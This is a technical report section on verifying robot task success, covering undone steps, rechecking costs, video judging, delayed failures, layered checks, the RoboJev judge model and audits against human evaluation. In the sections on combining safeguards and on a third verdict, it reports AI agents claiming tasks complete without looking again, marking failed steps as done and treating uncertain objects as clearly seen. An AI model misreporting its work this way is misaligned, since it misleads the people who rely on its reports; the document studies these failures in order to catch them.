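Wang and colleagues warn that two tasks with identical written descriptions can produce different results if evaluators check for success at different times. When two studies report different success rates for the "same" placement task, readers should therefore compare when each study checked for success before concluding that one robot is better.

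### When a later action undoes an earlier step

Xie and colleagues measured this problem in 13 LEAF tasks where the simulator could track each completed step. A later action undid a completed step in 36% of attempts by Claude Opus 5.5 and in about half of the attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Depending on the model, agents restored all the lost progress in only 10% to 32% of those attempts. Opus therefore lost progress and never fully restored it in at least 24% of all its attempts (36% × 68%).

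The robot often disturbed one object while handling another. In one task, the robot puts three blocks on marks on a table and then opens a box. If a block is behind the box, the opening lid sweeps it off its mark. In another task, the robot stands bottles on a small table with one short leg. When it adds a heavy bottle, the table rocks and the bottles already there fall over. Even opening the gripper can push a neighbouring cup off its mat, because the fingers spread sideways.

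The researchers designed the tasks to cause trouble, so the agents' behaviour after the damage is more informative than these percentages. In the logs, agents that had marked a step as done usually concentrated on the remaining objects and seldom rechecked the earlier ones. An accurate check after every step would not have prevented the resulting errors, because each verdict could have been correct when the agent made it.

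Sometimes the robot can avoid the damage by changing the order of its actions. It could close the drawer before standing bottles on the cabinet, or open the box before placing blocks behind it. To do this, the agent must anticipate that one action could disturb the result of an earlier one. If it does not, it has to look again to discover the damage.

### Checking earlier steps again

One of the five written rules in LEAF-Lite, which reduced false completion claims in LEAF, requires an agent to check every earlier step whenever it completes a new one. GPT-6.1 Sol restored all the lost progress in 25% of damaged attempts without LEAF-Lite and 60% with it, although the other four rules may account for part of the gain. With EmbodiedEvo, a system that has the agent record lessons during the task, the share was 50%.

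Checking everything after each step quickly adds up. A task with n steps needs

n(n + 1)/2

individual checks, or 15 for five steps and 55 for ten. One image may cover several objects, but if they are in different rooms, the robot has to go back to each of them.

More checks also mean more false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 5% of real successes and the errors are independent, the chance that all 15 checks pass in a flawless five-step run is 0.95¹⁵, or 46%. In more than half of such runs, the robot would try to correct a step that had succeeded, and might knock the object over. Checking again before any correction would reduce this risk if the first error was random.

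The robot could make fewer checks by repeating them only when it has reason to suspect damage. Contact with a table, an unexpected jolt or the movement of a drawer would trigger new checks of the objects nearby. The robot would then check all the goal conditions once more at the end, after withdrawing its arm. This would catch damage that no sensor registered at the time, but possibly too late for an easy repair.

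In one WorldLeague task, a robot has to clear a kitchen work area, deliver an apple and inspect the area again. After the delivery, an obstruction returns. GPT-6 Astra noticed it, put it back in storage and only then declared the task complete. GPT-6.1 Sol earned no credit on the same task. Each model had only one run, so the comparison doesn't establish that Astra is generally better at checking again, but it shows that a current model can do so when instructed to.

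### Continuous video

Video can reveal motion that a single picture cannot. For example, two images of a ball on a table, taken a second apart, show whether it is rolling. With a camera focal length of 600 pixels, a plate 1 metre away that slides sideways by 1 centimetre moves 6 pixels in the image. Video can also record a brief event, such as a splash behind a cup, that leaves no visible trace in the robot's final picture.

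Gemini Robotics ER 2 judges success and failure from video, partly because objects can fall, roll or spill after a check. Hansen and Xu write that a robot using it can retry a failed step without restarting the whole sequence and does not have to pause for each judgment.

Its scores for timing events and tracking progress do not measure how many delayed failures it catches or how many false alarms it raises. The average timing error of 0.96 seconds is about twice WorldLeague's dwell time, so a robot would do better to start the dwell timer from its gripper readings than from the model's estimate of when the gripper let go. A cup standing securely and one about to tip would both belong to the final level of progress, so a model with a better progress score would not necessarily be better at telling them apart.

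Processing time can also make a report out of date. WorldLeague's simulated world generally keeps running while a model processes a request, which during these tasks took GPT-6.1 Sol about 7 seconds on average and Claude Fable 5.2 about 17. A verdict based on a single image may therefore describe the scene as it was several seconds earlier. If the cup fell while the model was examining the image, the model would describe the image correctly, but its report that the cup was on the shelf would be false. Comparing the image with a new one just before reporting would catch this, and simple change-detection software might be enough.

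### After the robot has left

Continuous video can show a delayed failure only while a camera is pointing at the object. A wrist camera moves away with the arm, and a mobile robot's cameras move away with the robot. If a plate slides off a shelf two minutes after the robot has gone to another room, the robot's last recording of the plate will show a successful placement, and further analysis of that recording cannot reveal the fall.

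A fixed camera can keep monitoring the scene, but it may not show a bottle leaking inside a closed box or a cup that has rolled behind a cabinet. Other sensors can detect some of these failures. A scale under the box would register the leak only once liquid ran out of the box, while a moisture sensor inside could detect it earlier.

If no sensor can keep monitoring the result, the robot can at least report when it last observed it. For example, it can report "the cup was on the shelf at 14:02" instead of "the cup is on the shelf", which becomes false if the cup falls at 14:04. Before pouring tea into the cup, the robot should take a new image instead of relying on the earlier check.

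## Combining safeguards and measuring what still gets through

No single safeguard stops every kind of false success, so a robot that puts a cup on a shelf needs several. Their order matters because some depend on others.

### One check for the cup

The designer starts by defining success as a set of physical facts. The cup the person asked for must be upright, the board must support its base, no finger may touch it, and these conditions must all hold for a short time. This step takes none of the robot's time, but an error here carries over into every later stage.

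Such errors are common even in simulators. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the success rules for 142 tasks in three simulated benchmarks and found 61 defects in 49 of the tasks. Forty let an unfinished task pass, and the other 21 rejected a finished one. One rule counted an object as placed on a stand if it was within 3 centimetres of the stand horizontally and the software had commanded both grippers to open. This rule accepted a computer mouse that the robot was still holding 21 centimetres above the stand.

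Song and colleagues repaired the rules in a fixed order. They first replaced indirect signals, such as the command to open, with physical measurements, such as the force between finger and object. They then matched the conditions to the instruction, and finally required those conditions to hold for one second. The one-second requirement alone would not have fixed the rule for the stand, because a robot can hold a mouse in the air for much longer than that.

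Judging success in some tasks also requires knowing what happened along the way. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) defines success by required outcomes and constraints on the process. In one task, the robot has to lift a piece of jelly, return it and release it without damaging it at any point.

The remaining stages take place while the robot works. The times below are invented, but they give an idea of the relative costs.

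| Stage | False success it removes | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm aside and take a new image | The fingers hide a gap under the cup | 2 seconds |
| Ask whether the cup's base and the board's edge are visible, then judge the image | The judge infers contact that it cannot see | 4 seconds |
| If they are not visible, take a side view | The cup is in front of the shelf | 6 seconds |
| If look-alike states remain, touch the rim lightly | The cup is leaning on a jug | 4 seconds |
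| Wait for the cup to settle | The cup is rocking and about to fall | 1 second |
| Look again after each later step | The robot has since knocked the cup over | 3 seconds per step |

If the first view is clear, the robot can skip the side view and the touch, and the check takes 7 seconds. Running every stage up to settling takes 17 seconds, and three later steps add another 9. The touch comes before the wait because the touch could set the cup rocking.

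Agents often skip even the first of these stages. In the 23 tasks where Bai and colleagues analysed false claims of completion, Claude Code made 69.7% of its false claims without looking again, and Codex made 92.1% of its false claims that way. In a case from *World Action Agent*, an agent described a bowl as centred and supported and then released it, but the task had failed. A description made before the release could not have established where the bowl ended up.

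### A third verdict

The evidence at any of these stages may be too weak to show whether the task succeeded, so a check should have three possible verdicts. It reports success if there is evidence for every required fact, failure if there is clear evidence against any of them, and "cannot tell" otherwise.

What the robot does with "cannot tell" depends on what is missing:

- If something hides the cup's base, the robot looks again from another direction.
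- If two physical states would look the same from every available view, it applies a physical test.
- If no safe test would separate them, it asks a person.
- If nobody is available, it reports the doubt, for example "I released the cup at 14:02 but could not see its base", and postpones any step that depends on the cup, such as pouring tea.

*When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark in which robots answer questions about their surroundings, similarly treats declining to answer as appropriate when the answer requires opening or moving something or changing the viewpoint. It counts a hedged guess as an answer. The same rule suits a completion check, because planning software that receives "probably on the shelf" may start the next step.

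Models do not always decline when they should. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) examined cases where GPT-5.4, an older model, acted on an instruction it should have questioned. In 964 of them it picked one plausible target for an ambiguous instruction, and in 702 it treated an uncertain object as if it had seen it clearly. These are planning errors, but a judge looking for a hidden cup could make the second kind. Asking separately whether the cup is visible makes this less likely, because ordinary code can then turn a "no" into "cannot tell".

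A check that always returned the third verdict, "cannot tell", would never report a false success, but it would be useless. If a robot places 500 cups a day and the check leaves 20% undecided, someone has to inspect 100 cups a day. A published error rate therefore means little without the share of cases the check left undecided.

A correct verdict also has to change what the robot does. *FEIJOA* (2026) studied 20 steps in which a mobile robot had failed to place an object or wipe a surface. The agent in charge marked the failed step as done in 9 cases when it received only a status message, in 6 when it had images from before and after the step, and in 2 when it had both the images and a separate verifier's verdict. The researchers found these failures by checking the verifier's failure verdicts, so the sample appears to leave out any failures that the verifier missed. The comparison shows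 that a clear verdict helps an agent, but it doesn't measure how often the verifier is right.

Detecting a failure may not be enough to fix it. Bai and colleagues had software retry grasps and placements that failed a check. Only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp, and the agent's overall success rate did not improve.

### RoboJev on familiar and unfamiliar robots

A vision-language model could do the judging in the second and third stages. Chen released RoboJev, a model built for this purpose, in October 2026. It receives the instruction, ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera and, where available, the final frame from each other camera. It then calculates a probability of success from the relative scores it assigns to "true" and "false" as the answer. One judgment takes about a quarter of a second on a data-centre processor, not counting the time to prepare the video.

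Chen built RoboJev by training a general judging model, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 additional records of robot attempts. His tests used new recordings of a familiar robot, the SO-101 arm, and recordings from laboratories and robots absent from this training. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Judge | Familiar robot, 268 attempts | Unseen laboratories and robots, 459 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| RoboJev | 95.2% | 78.2% |
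| JEV-27B-VL | 88.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

RoboJev's score fell 17 percentage points on the unfamiliar recordings. The score of JEV-27B-VL, which had none of the extra robot training, fell almost 9, so roughly half of RoboJev's drop may come from the recordings being harder to judge. The other half suggests that much of what RoboJev learned was specific to the familiar setup. A new task alone made less difference. RoboJev still scored 92.5% on 80 SO-101 attempts at two tasks that Chen had left out of the robot-specific training.

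Astra and Opus received only four frames, so the table is not a fair comparison of them with the other two. It does show that recent general models, which FailBench did not include, can also score below 80% in unfamiliar conditions.

RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable on the unfamiliar recordings, where they differed from the actual share of successes by about 15 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 on the familiar robot. A designer who wanted RoboJev to output "cannot tell" whenever its probability was near one half would have to test that rule on the robot it will be used with.

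A third test used 200 videos published online, each from a different collection. One person labelled them all and found the outcome ambiguous in 65. RoboJev was right on 126 of the other 135, or 93.3%. If it also had to answer yes or no on the ambiguous videos, and did no better than chance, it would be right on about 79% of the 200.

Chen lists several reasons why a recording may not show whether the task succeeded: the object or target is out of view, the video ends too soon, or a brief event falls between the sampled frames. Another annotator might have found more or fewer ambiguous cases.

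### Why stacked checks disappoint

A second check can catch failures that the first one misses. If each check misses 10% of failures and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1% of failures (0.10 × 0.10).

Now suppose that half of each check's misses are failures that neither can see, such as a loose plug that looks latched. These make up 5% of all failures, and both checks always miss them. Each check also misses 5 of the other 95 in every 100. If those misses are independent, the share of failures that pass both checks is

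0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² = 0.0526

or about 5.3%. The second check halves the number of undetected failures instead of cutting it by nine tenths. A third check of the same kind hardly helps, but it rejects more real successes. The last column assumes that each check independently rejects 5% of them.

| Number of checks | Failures missed, independent errors | Failures missed, shared blind spot | Real successes rejected |
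|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 14.3% |

Real judges share errors. In FailBench, Navasardyan and colleagues found 59 attempts that 11 of the 13 judges all got wrong. If the judges had erred independently, at their published accuracies, there would probably have been no such attempts.

Two checks can miss the same failure for several reasons. If a vision-language model and a position rule both use the front camera, both can miss that a cup is in front of the shelf rather than on it. The checks can also use the same faulty definition of success, or both run just before the cup falls. Two models may also have learned the same mistakes. About a fifth of RoboJev's training examples had labels on which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol agreed, and Chen warns that agreement may not remove errors the models share. RoboJev's judgment may therefore be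 less independent than it seems when Astra controls the robot.

A check that gathers different evidence is therefore usually more useful than another check of the same image. To measure how much it adds, the designer has to test it on failures that the first check accepted. In the example above, the second check misses 10% of all failures but 53% of those the first accepts. Bedi tested his detectors this way, using only attempts that a simple rule had already passed.

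### Auditing the reports

Nobody knows in advance how many failures all the safeguards will miss, so the designer has to measure what gets through. To do this, the designer can audit a random sample of the robot's success reports, comparing each with the actual outcome. For the cup, a person could go to the shelf and inspect it by hand. Watching the robot's own video is less reliable, because the person can't see anything the camera missed.

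In simulation, RUIBench works out the result from its logs, never shows it to the agent, and does not end the episode when the agent reaches the goal. The agent therefore has to judge for itself when it has finished.

A simulated benchmark's rules for scoring success also need checking. When Song and colleagues rescored the same runs with their repaired rules, the result changed for up to 9.1% of a policy's runs. In the 9.1% case, every change was a success that the old rules had missed. The old rules had also counted some failures as successes. In a task called "click bell", none of the π0.5 policy's successes counted under the repaired rules, because the gripper had stopped above the bell without touching it. Among the other policies, X-VLA's success rate on the task fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all of its successes.

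An audit should report results separately for each mechanism, because an overall average can hide large differences between them. Suppose 6 of 300 audited reports are false, or 2%. If all 6 come from the 30 placements in which a jug hid part of the cup, the rate for those placements is 20%. In a kitchen where a jug hides part of the cup in half of all placements, 10% of the reports would be false.

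Matched pairs test look-alike states directly. The designer sets up two scenes that look nearly the same to the robot's camera, such as a cup standing beside a jug and a cup leaning on it. The check has to accept the first and reject the second. A check that always answers "success" gets half the scenes right but never both scenes in a pair. A check that answers "cannot tell" for both has correctly reported that it can't separate them, and the designer can then see whether the next stage does.

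To find delayed failures, the auditor inspects some results immediately and others after an hour or after the robot's next task. If 2% of reported successes are false when checked immediately and 5% are false an hour later, about 3% failed during that hour.

Finding no errors does not mean that there are none. If a fraction p of success reports is false, the chance that n randomly chosen reports contain no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of roughly

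3/n

If an audit of 300 reports finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 reports without an error. If the auditor divides the 300 equally among four mechanisms, the error rate for each could be as high as 3.9%, because each group has only 75 reports. These figures assume that the reports are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work, so a test of 300 cups on one shelf in one afternoon provides little evidence about other shelves.

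### AutoEval and human evaluators

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) compared automated verdicts with human evaluation on real robots. The system runs a control policy on an arm, judges the result from the final image and uses a second policy to reset the scene for the next trial. The judge is a vision-language model fine-tuned on about 1,000 labelled images per scene, and the researchers used it only after its accuracy exceeded 95%. In some scenes it could also return "invalid", for example when an object was out of reach. If repeated resets failed, the system messaged a person. One robot ran about 850 trials in 24 hours and needed human help three times.

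The researchers evaluated six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each method for every combination of policy and task. These totals are sums of their published counts.

| Task | Successes according to AutoEval | Successes in human evaluation | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 104 | 98 | 300 |
| Close the drawer | 165 | 153 | 300 |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 46 | 46 | 300 |
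| Put the eggplant in the sink | 47 | 47 | 300 |
| Fold the cloth | 46 | 35 | 300 |
| All tasks | 408 | 379 | 1,500 |

The two sets of success rates rose and fell together closely, with an average correlation of 0.942 out of a maximum of 1. But correlation does not measure how many verdicts were wrong. It would still be 1 if the automated rate were always 10 percentage points too high. Even a correct success rate can include wrong verdicts, because false successes and missed successes can cancel out.

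AutoEval and the human evaluation gave different success counts in 12 of the 30 combinations of policy and task, and AutoEval's count was higher in 10 of those 12. The largest gap was in cloth folding, where AutoEval recorded 12 successes for the Open π0 policy and the human evaluation recorded 3. As a result, the policy ranked second on that task under AutoEval but fourth under the human evaluation. Chance may explain some of the differences, because the two methods used separate trials.

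Zhou and colleagues learned more by examining 50 trials of one policy on the sink task individually. In three of them, the system wrongly recorded a success after a reset had failed. The eggplant was probably still in the sink from the previous trial, so the final image showed the goal met regardless of what the policy had done. Three errors in 50 trials are compatible with a true error rate of about 1% to 17%. The totals for this task match exactly, so they don't reveal these errors. Comparing the first and last images of each trial, as Du and colleagues did with their clips, would probably have caught them.
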